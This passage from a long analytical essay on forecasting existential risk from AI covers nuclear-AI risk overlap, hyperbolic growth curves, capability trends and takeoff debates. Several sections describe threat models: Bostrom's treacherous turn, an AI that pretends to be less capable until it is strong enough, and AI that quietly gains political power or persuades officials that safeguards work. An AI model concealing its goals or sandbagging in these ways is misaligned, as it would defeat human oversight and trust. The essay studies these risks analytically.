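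They were less reassuring about the other methods. They could not rule out extinction through engineered pathogens, and they concluded that mass-producing extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, though it was unclear how AI would help. Nuclear weapons could also be used in a combined attack, for example to strike communities that had isolated themselves from a pandemic. Leaving the nuclear route out of an estimate of AI extinction risk would therefore lower the estimate only a little, unless it gave much weight to combined attacks.

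The study covered only extinction. It did not consider an AI that used a nuclear war, or the threat of one, to break governments and take permanent control, which would not require killing the people on every island. The study therefore does not show that nuclear weapons matter little to existential risk from AI.

### What a nuclear war would do to AI

A large nuclear war would probably hit the countries that lead in AI. It could destroy data centres, power stations and chip factories, and kill many of the engineers who know how to rebuild them. If the war began because one side feared the other's lead in AI, these facilities might be among the first targets.

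A nuclear war could stall AI development for decades. If AI is a threshold hazard, a long delay could move the danger beyond 2100, which would lower estimates for this century even though the danger might only have been postponed. Survivors could use the delay to learn how to make AI safe. They could also restart the work under a military government that cared less about safety, which is close to what one of Grilo's critics feared. A limited war, or the expectation of one, might speed up military AI instead.

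### Combining the numbers

In the 2022 tournament, the nuclear experts gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and the AI experts a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe. If the two were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be 0.92 × 0.88, and the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.92 × 0.88 ≈ 19%

Adding the figures gives 20%, because it counts the 1% chance of both catastrophes twice.

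The two are probably not independent, because hostility between great powers could make both more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 25% chance of intense rivalry this century:

| | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry (25%) | 20% | 30% | 44% | 6% |
| No intense rivalry (75%) | 4% | 6% | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| Overall | 8% | 12% | 18.3% | 1.7% |

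The overall figures for the two dangers are still 8% and 12%. The shared cause slightly lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the two now tend to happen in the same futures, but it nearly doubles the chance of both happening. In this example, preventing the rivalry would cut the chance of at least one catastrophe almost in half, to 9.8%. A government that ranked the two dangers and worked only on the larger one could miss this opportunity.

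This calculation assumes that the 8% and 12% estimates already account for the rivalry. If the nuclear experts had ignored AI's effect on the chance of war, their 8% would be too low, and no formula for combining the two estimates would correct it.

A different problem is that a nuclear war AI helped to start could count under either risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a nuclear war in which AI plays no important part, a 3% chance of one that AI causes, and a 4% chance of some other AI catastrophe. For simplicity, suppose also that at most one of these can happen.

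| Where the AI-caused war goes | Nuclear war | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Under AI | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| Under both | 8% | 7% | 15% |
| Under neither | 5% | 4% | 9% |

The first two rules give the right total but rank the risks in opposite orders. When separate groups of specialists make the estimates, they can easily end up following one of the last two. Nuclear experts may include every nuclear war while AI experts include everything AI causes, or each group may leave the overlap to the other.

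*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, uses an explicit rule to classify nuclear wars involving AI. If a misaligned AGI causes the war, it counts as loss of control. If people still control the AI but it makes the war more likely or worse, the war goes into a second category of AI-related catastrophe. Assuming AGI by 2070, the essay puts existential catastrophe at 5.7% for loss of control and 6% for the second category, which also covers engineered pandemics. On these estimates, the risk from misaligned AI is near the first figure, while the total of nearly 12% covers every catastrophe involving AI. Both numbers are rough, since they depend on public forecasts from Metaculus and on guesses in the essay about how to divide them.

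Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey disagreed about whether AI is part of every route to catastrophe. Some of that disagreement may come from how they classify catastrophes with more than one cause. Two people might both expect a 5% chance of a catastrophe that AI causes alone and a 10% chance of a war or pandemic in which AI plays some part, but one could attribute all 15% to AI and the other only the 5%. Asking whether the catastrophe would have happened without AI would separate the risks better, though people would still find that hard to judge.

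The order of events matters as well, because an extinction in 2040 rules out another in 2080. Suppose there is an 8% chance that nuclear war causes extinction before dangerous AI exists, and a 12% chance that AI does so later if humanity is still there. The chance that AI ends humanity is then 0.92 × 12%, or about 11%, and the total is about 19%. But if a forecaster's 12% already allows for the possibility that nuclear war ends humanity first, adding it to the 8% is correct and the total is 20%. Survey questions seldom make clear which of these two probabilities forecasters should give.

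The correction is small at these levels, and it does not apply in the same way to catastrophes that most people survive. If a nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity in the 2030s, billions of survivors could still face an AI catastrophe later. Their risk might be higher or lower than 12%, depending on how the war had affected AI development and the governments that were supposed to control it.

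## What can a growth curve forecast, and how have long trends ended?

The risk from AI this century depends partly on how soon very capable systems arrive. Many people estimate that date by trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and assuming that it will also describe the future. The method has a decent short-range record. On the questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by 2025, forecasters did not beat a rule that continued the current trend. Over longer periods, extrapolation can go badly wrong. Two famous curves, one for world population and one for world output, fitted thousands of years of history but then reached infinity within a human lifetime, and the population curve has already failed.

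### Infinite people by Friday the 13th

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

If a population's growth rate is constant, it grows exponentially, doubling at fixed intervals. Biologists usually expect the rate to fall as crowding gets worse, which gives an S-shaped "logistic" curve that levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles follow such a curve quite well. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people were different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population could protect itself better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They assumed that

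growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

where N is the number of people and a and k are constants. Solving this equation gives a population that depends on the time left before a particular date. They estimated the constants from 24 published figures for world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at 2026.87, which is about 13 November 2026, and N becomes infinite.

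Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles whenever about half the remaining time has passed. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next three doublings would take about 34, 17 and 8 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 67 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. An exponential curve also gets very steep, but it never reaches infinity.

The formula typically differed from the historical figures by about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it themselves to within about 10. They also ran the formula backwards for fun, which gave a date for the first human being of 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

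Von Foerster was arguing for birth control. Time magazine explained that year that he did not expect an infinite population. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

### How the population left the curve

| Year | Formula | Real population | Growth rate in the formula |
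|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% a year |

The formula gives about 205 billion people for 1 January 2026. The formula was bound to fail before then, because people cannot reproduce that fast. Even if nobody died, growth of 14% a year would require every woman and girl to have a baby about every three and a half years.

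The actual population growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to a later study of long-run growth by the economist David Roodman. The formula does not reach 2.1% until about 1980, so the population was ahead of the curve during the 1960s and 1970s. It did not fall below the curve until the mid-1990s, and someone who watched only the total would have seen the slowdown almost thirty years late.

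The trend ended because people began having smaller families, not because of famine or another disaster. Better food, sanitation and medicine first cut death rates, which made the population grow faster. Birth rates fell later, as more children survived, more women got an education and paid work, and contraception spread. China's government forced births down, but they also fell in many countries where no government set a limit. Von Foerster's equation assumes that extra food leads to extra people, as it had for most of history. That link stopped holding once people began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

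Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the hyperbola to population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that it fits only from about 1700, when growth sped up sharply, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His refitted curve reaches infinity in 2030, close to the original date. The slower curve that fits the earlier data does not reach infinity until 3130, so a forecast made from that data would have given a date more than a thousand years later. If the population had stayed on the slower curve, there would be only 0.8 billion people today.

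World population must have started to fall behind Yakovenko's hyperbolic curve before 2000, though he dates the end of hyperbolic growth to after 2000. His curve gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.2 billion. He plots one divided by the population, which makes a gap between two large populations look small.

Yakovenko also modified the equation so that the population peaks instead of becoming infinite. The new curve fits the data since 1700 well and puts the peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. His peak already looks too low, because there were 8.06 billion people in 2023 and the number was rising by about 70 million a year. The decline is even less plausible, because the population would have to shrink by an average of 75 million a year, and only about 60 million people now die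 each year. Deaths will increase as the population ages, but without a disaster, births would still have to nearly stop. His curve falls steeply only because he chose an equation that makes it fall as fast as it rose.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

Population growth slowed, but the economy kept growing, and people's ability to invent things may depend more on how much they produce than on how many of them there are. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) therefore studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The early figures are rough guesses, but the overall acceleration is not in much doubt, because output doubled between 2000 and 2019 and the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years.

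Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives an informal version of his model:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + ε

Here y is output and s is a constant. The exponent B measures how much faster a bigger economy grows. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46%. The term δ represents steady gains or losses, such as machines wearing out, and ε represents a random shock at every moment. Without δ and ε, the equation is von Foerster's with output in place of people.

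The shocks have lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, while an early invention speeds it up. Roodman ran the fitted model many times from 10,000 BCE, with different random shocks each time. In one of the first twenty runs, output became infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it was still finite in 5000 CE. The median date for infinite output was 1527.

Starting the model from the real output of 2019 removes most of that spread. The economy is now so large that the first term in the equation dominates, and random variation has little time to affect the result. The median year of explosion becomes 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69.

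A rough calculation shows that this date depends much more on the long history than on recent growth. If B is 0.55 and there are no shocks, a curve that reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 must have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019 (1/(0.55 × 28)). The doubling since 2000 is only 3.7% a year. At that rate, with the same B, the curve reaches infinity around 2068.

Roodman tested the model 14 times, each time fitting it to the data up to a certain year and checking where the next figure fell in the range it predicted. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly across that range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was in the top tenth, and all four figures since 1990 were low. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier record implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. The equation could therefore easily be wrong, so the 1 in 10^69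 should carry no weight as a probability about the real world.

The model still deserves more attention than a curve that happens to fit, because ordinary economic reasoning leads to the same shape. Suppose output is technology multiplied by a bundle of labour, machines and skills, and both start at 1. In one generation, investment adds 1 to each, so output rises from 1 to 2 × 2 = 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds 4 to each. Both rise from 2 to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36, which is ninefold growth compared with fourfold in the first generation.

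Technology makes this acceleration possible because any number of people can use an idea at once, while only one farmer can plough a given field. The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids the explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world becomes. Roodman finds that hard to believe, since richer societies spend more on research. But his theory does not easily explain why growth per person in the leading economies has been fairly steady for two centuries.

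### From explosion to implosion

Infinite output is impossible, so Roodman looked for what the model leaves out. New ideas take time to spread, and adding any delay makes output very large instead of infinite. The model also omits natural resources, so he added a stock that sunlight slowly renews and production uses up. In the simulation, these resources help the economy for thousands of years and bring its take-off about a thousand years sooner. The booming economy then uses them up faster than they can recover, and both resources and output crash.

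Roodman doesn't offer the crash as a forecast. In the simulation, people always damage nature at the same rate per unit of output, but real people might switch to cleaner energy. He takes the explosion and the crash as signs that the human economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion and mentions "an AI dystopia" among the ways growth could end in collapse.

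A good fit to a hyperbola supports one forecast, that the pattern will end before the curve reaches infinity. Von Foerster and colleagues gave a latest possible date for this in population growth, and they were right that something would have to change before then. But they could not have learned from their 24 figures that the change would be smaller families, because the figures were just as compatible with a famine, a war or a slow levelling-off. Their margin of about five years either way covered the scatter of the data around the curve, but not the possibility that population would stop following it.

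To forecast the end of the trend, someone in 1960 would have needed to study why couples have children. Falling birth rates in many rich countries already provided evidence about this, but world population totals hide it. Roodman's model has the same limitation. Whether an economic boom would end in a crash depends on how much of each resource is left and how people respond to shortages, and past output figures show neither.

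### AI capability curves in 2026

The curves for AI cover a few years instead of thousands, and their data are much better. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had been improving by about 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

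A straight line through Epoch AI's scores can forecast later ones well or badly. A line from the first reasoning model on the index's frontier, at 136.6 in September 2024, to o3-pro, at 147.5 in June 2025, gives 162 for June 2026. The best model that month, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. The close match is partly luck, because a line ending at o3, two months before o3-pro, gives 167. Both forecasts are far better than one based on the older trend of 6 points a year, which was a good guide until developers changed how they trained their models. Extended from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that trend gives 142, which is 20 points too low, as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

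Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola like von Foerster's. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it forecast the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including the Capabilities Index. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on those three measures, but several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test could not settle how fast progress will be. The fourth measure, which tests models on unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training is easier.

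The bend may also be less uniform across companies than the index shows. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so the leading edge has not sped up twice. On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration could come from the same shift to reasoning models a year later, and would be little evidence about whether AI now speeds up its own development.

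METR's time horizon, which the LEAP panel also forecast, has units that are easier to understand. The main measure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the 50% horizon, which requires a model to succeed half the time rather than 80% of the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR (2026) later put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days using its original tasks and 89 days using a larger set. The 20-day difference matters because the horizon grows about tenfold in a year at the first rate and about seventeenfold at the second.

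Going from a 16-hour task to one of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes seven doublings. That is about 20 months if each doubling takes 89 days, or four years if each takes seven months.

METR fits an exponential curve because, up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR has seen no slowdown, so it doesn't use a logistic curve. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential one, so tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. The horizons measured so far would look almost the same whether AI progress were to level off soon or after another thousandfold increase.

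The horizon is also becoming harder to measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable, because it has too few long tasks to test the best models. In a November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) emphasize the growing difficulty of measurement as much as the progress.

### The sharp bend in OpenAI's data

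Pretraining loss does not run out of hard questions in the same way. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Anyone extending the earlier line would have expected the next nine months' improvement to take more than five years.

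How fast the loss falls from here depends on what caused the bend. If AI has begun to speed up the research, the fast decline could continue or get faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the delayed improvements arrived together when it solved the problem. In that case, the pace should drop once the company has caught up. Toby Ord suspects that the bend comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of text. The models so far fit all three explanations, and a few more would help to separate them.

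Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers, which has produced much of the recent progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Mowshowitz, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153 on Epoch AI's index, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed nearly all of the progress.

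### Ability is not harm

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show what the model could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The other two measures are closer to practical ability, but they mainly cover tasks that are easy to score. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any job for a day. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while most real work is messier and involves other people.

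Von Foerster's graph plotted population, and overpopulation was the disaster he was warning about, but none of the AI graphs plots harm. A score of 170 could belong to a system that reliably does what its makers want or to one that is waiting for a chance to escape their control. The curves are good evidence about Carlsmith's first premise, that very capable systems will be possible and affordable. They provide almost no evidence about whether such systems would seek power or whether people could stop them.

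To turn a capability curve into a probability of catastrophe, a forecaster also has to estimate how the danger in a given year depends on how capable AI is. Suppose two people agree that the best model will score 190 in 2028. One thinks a world with such systems has a 0.01% chance of catastrophe each year, and the other thinks the chance is 5%. They could agree about every point on the curve, past and future, and still differ by a factor of 500 about the danger.

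## Why would a sudden collapse not show in the curve beforehand?

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart in which the same past can lead to unlimited wealth or human extinction. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* plots US output per person from 1870 to 2024 and extends it to 2050 in four ways. Output per person had grown by about 1.9% a year, or 18-fold in all, despite two world wars and the Great Depression. An orange line continues at that pace. A green line, which they find more reasonable, adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade and leaves people a few thousand dollars a year richer by 2050. A red line soars because machines have learned to produce everything, and a purple line falls to zero because machines have driven people extinct.

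According to Moneywise, a co-founder of Anthropic shared the chart, the *Financial Times* cited it, and a Deutsche Bank strategist based a note to clients on it. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained, correctly, that neither extreme line came from a model or even a spreadsheet. Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical. They drew them to illustrate ideas people discuss, so the chart isn't an estimate of how likely either outcome is. The purple line is also not quite right as a drawing. If nobody is left, output per person is undefined because the population is zero, and if machines kept producing while the population shrank, it would rise until the last person died.

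Still, the chart shows that the same 154 years of growth could come before either extinction or abundance, since the red and purple lines share every data point up to 2024. Wynne and Derr write that there is "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme. This is correct as a description of the growth data, but the data would contain little evidence of a coming extinction even if one were coming.

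### What fifty safe years can show

Under Bayes' theorem, an observation changes a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a certain danger exists, and then nothing happens for some years. If there is no danger, safe years are certain. The updated belief is

P(danger | safe years) = 0.1 × P(safe years | danger) / (0.1 × P(safe years | danger) + 0.9)

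Suppose the danger, if it exists, has a constant hazard of 2% a year. The chance of 50 safe years is then 0.98^50, or about 36%. The formula gives 0.036/0.936, so the belief drops from 10% to about 4%. Now suppose the danger is a threshold hazard and AI has not yet reached the threshold. The chance of 50 safe years is 100% even if the danger is real, so the formula gives 0.1/1.0 and the belief stays at 10%.

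| Safe years | Belief in a constant 2% hazard | Belief in a threshold hazard not yet reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 10% |
| 50 | 3.9% | 10% |
| 150 | 0.5% | 10% |

A record as long as the Dallas chart would nearly rule out a constant hazard, but it would not be evidence against a threshold hazard. Better data would not help, because even daily output figures accurate to the nearest dollar would be equally likely under both hypotheses.

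In practice nobody knows where the threshold is, so safe progress is some evidence of safety. Suppose there are ten levels of AI capability and a 10% chance that one of them is deadly. Each level is equally likely to be the deadly one, and reaching it would cause disaster at once. If AI passes four levels safely, the chance that a deadly level exists falls from 10% to 6.25%, because four of its ten possible positions are ruled out. But the chance that the next level is deadly rises slightly, from 1% to 1.04%. Safe progress can therefore be a reason to worry less about AI in general, but not about the next model. If disaster could come years after AI crossed the threshold, four safe levels would be even weaker evidence.

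### The chicken and the farmer

Philosophers knew this problem long before AI. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken that expects food whenever it sees the man who feeds it, until one day he wrings its neck. Nassim Nicholas Taleb retold the story in *The Black Swan* (2007) with a turkey that a butcher feeds for a thousand days before Thanksgiving. If the turkey used Laplace's rule of succession, its estimated chance of going unfed the next day would fall with every feeding and reach its lowest value, 1 in 1,002, just before the butcher killed it.

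The turkey is wrong to treat its meals as evidence of the butcher's intentions, because someone keeping it as a pet would also feed it every day. Its weight is a closer parallel to a growth curve. The turkey might take a steady rise in weight as a sign that its life was improving, but the butcher kills it once it is heavy enough. If AI is a threshold hazard, rising capability could likewise look like progress while bringing a catastrophe closer.

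The turkey story is easy to overuse. Most things that have continued for a long time continue for a while longer, so anyone who expected every unbroken record to end in sudden collapse would nearly always be wrong. In the table above, the uneventful record leaves the belief in a threshold hazard at 10%, so the reasons for starting at 10% have to come from somewhere else. A turkey could learn what happens to other turkeys in November. For AI, the reasons have to come from arguments and experiments about what goals such systems acquire and whether people can control them. Someone who finds those arguments weak might start at 0.01%, and an uneventful record would leave that belief unchanged too.

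Waiting can't refute the claim that a danger will show no signs until it strikes, and critics can fairly object to this. But there are other ways to learn about a danger. For example, a vet could tell whether a turkey was being fattened without watching it for a thousand days.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a version of the problem in which the data themselves are suspect, which he called the "treacherous turn". An AI with goals that people would not accept behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. It acts on its real goals only once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. Until then, it behaves as a safe system would, and it would have a reason to keep people confident in it.

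Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI that wants to destroy humanity. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it thinks it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would succeed. Its best plan is to wait a year and pretend to be less capable than it is. During that year, a graph of AI progress would look disappointing, and people watching it might relax.

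This argument depends on very reliable concealment. If a deceptive system had a 5% chance of giving itself away in each of 20 independent tests, it would have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of passing them all. A clean record would then cut a 10% suspicion of deception to about 4%, as 50 safe years did for the constant hazard. Good behaviour is uninformative only if the system can recognise nearly every test. Weaker systems with bad goals would probably slip more often, so good behaviour in weaker systems should be some evidence that their goals are good.

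### Would the world economy double first?

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued about whether AI's effects on the economy might give a warning even if its intentions are invisible. Yudkowsky doubts it and expects ordinary growth followed by a sudden end. Christiano expects AI to visibly transform the economy over several years before any system could take over.

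Christiano made his view testable by forecasting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If he is right, people will see several years of growth nearly seven times as fast as today's before anything faster, and governments will have time to react.

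Christiano's main reason for expecting smooth growth is that before anyone can build an extremely powerful machine, someone can build a slightly worse one, which would already be very valuable. Companies compete to make AI useful, so they should not leave large, easy improvements for one lucky team to find. British output rose fairly smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, and chess programs improved steadily for decades. AI Impacts applied Christiano's test to the whole history of world output, looking for times when output doubled over some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found such jumps only before 3000 BC, when the figures are little better than guesses. This supports Christiano's picture of how economies grow, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because no earlier technology could make its own plans.

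Yudkowsky answers that progress can be smooth on a graph but abrupt in its effects. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction dies out, shrinking to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, only 0.2% higher, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations.

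He also thinks regulation would keep useful AI out of the economic statistics. Self-driving cars need government approval, but an AI wouldn't need approval to destroy the world. He has seriously suggested that this might happen before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car.

His favourite precedent is human evolution. Brains had grown for hundreds of millions of years without any animal coming close to building a spaceship, and then one lineage went from chimpanzee-like abilities to space travel in about seven million years. If we scale the 500 million years of animal evolution down to the history of AI research since 1955, those seven million years become about one year. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so many easy improvements remained. AI companies are looking for such improvements and should find them earlier. That seems a good reason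 to give the chimpanzee comparison little weight, though it doesn't show that no sudden improvement is left to find.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Christiano himself gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. Forecasters on Metaculus gave his version of events a probability of about 69%, slightly lower than before the debate.

#### Simple arithmetic for a gradual takeoff

AI growth could be perfectly smooth and still fail Christiano's test. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* worked this out for a simple economy in which AI can replace people completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output multiplies by k every year. The first one-year period in which total output doubles begins when AI output reaches 1/(k − 2). The table shows how much total output would have grown over the four years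 before that period.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling begins, compared with human output | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | 185% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The dividing line is close to a tripling each year. Below that, the economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one, as Christiano expects. At tenfold growth, total output rises by only an eighth in the four years before the one-year doubling, and most of that rise comes in the fourth year. Someone who watched only total output would call the change sudden, even though no step in AI progress was larger than the one before.

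A very fast trend can go unnoticed in a total that is growing slowly. In 2026 the newsletter Import AI reported on work by economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, who estimated that the American "AI economy" was growing by 2,000% a year, or 21-fold. They also tried to explain why this growth is so hard to see in total output. If that rate lasted in the simple model above, total output would rise by only about 5% over four years, then double in the next year. The rate almost certainly won't last, because small sectors can multiply in ways that large ones can't, and AI is still far from replacing people completely.

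Very capable AI may also raise economic growth less than people expect. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled three scenarios for the Anthropic Institute. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output grows by 15% a year. Even at that rate, the economy would take about five years to double, which is slightly slower than the pace in Christiano's test.

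A takeoff can also be continuous and still leave little time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and clearly superhuman systems follow within another year.

#### The one bet they made

Since Yudkowsky and Christiano expect such different endings, they tried to find a nearer event on which they disagreed. This was very hard because both expected existing trends to continue for the time being. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, "these worlds look the same until you are dead." After months they settled on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

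AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Yudkowsky had considered this result twice as likely as Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky up to twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano had said in advance that a loss might raise his estimate of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

That seems too large a change for what the bet tested. Christiano listed reasons why the result would be weak evidence about smooth progress. Few people had invested in AI for proving theorems, there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and solving olympiad problems has little economic value. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* adds that AI systems had already been solving problems of similar difficulty before the contest, so the medal itself was not a jump. The bet showed that Christiano had underestimated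 how fast AI was progressing in mathematics, but only a sudden break from the trend would have supported Yudkowsky's view of how the world might end.

The economy can still give partial warning. Suppose someone who finds Christiano partly convincing thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will take control next year, and that a visible boom would already have begun in 60% of those cases. If there is no boom, their estimate for next year should drop to about 0.4%, but no further, because growth would look normal in the other 40% of cases. This reduction applies only to the near future, so the absence of a boom in 2026 is no reason to expect less danger in 2040.

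### Losing control before the boom

Christiano's test uses world output to track AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that output is a bad measure for this purpose. He is concerned with the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent a disaster. Advanced AI could cause both that loss and an economic boom, but the two may require different abilities and take different lengths of time, so he sees no reason to expect them together. He compares using output growth to predict AI to using the world's temperature to predict how much coal and oil people will burn.

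Before AI can speed up the whole economy, it has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces in many jobs, and companies have to design new products, test them and build factories. Gaining political power could require much less. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive for office work, but it could be a bargain as an adviser to a political faction. Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many products need to take over a market.

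An AI's opponents may be a small group of researchers who want stronger safeguards. It could then win without conquering anything, by helping to persuade officials that the existing safeguards work. Governments could also keep their best systems secret for military reasons, so very capable AI could exist for years without adding to civilian output.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not clearly speed up until about 1850. For the peoples of the Americas, the point of no return came long before growth accelerated. World output would have been a poor warning for them in any case, because it adds the conquerors' gains to the losses of the conquered.

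He allows that the point of no return could also come during a boom or years after one, and he warns against relying on one historical comparison. European empires also took centuries to expand, which gave many of their opponents time to see what was happening. The example shows that control and output can change independently, but how often they would do so with AI is a matter of judgement.

Economists have looked for better indicators than total output, but these are ambiguous too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* considers the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, per dollar of output. This ratio might rise at first, as companies build data centres before automation is extensive enough to pay off, and later fall as each machine produces more. Either a rise or a fall could therefore mean that a takeoff was beginning.

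#### Output that never falls

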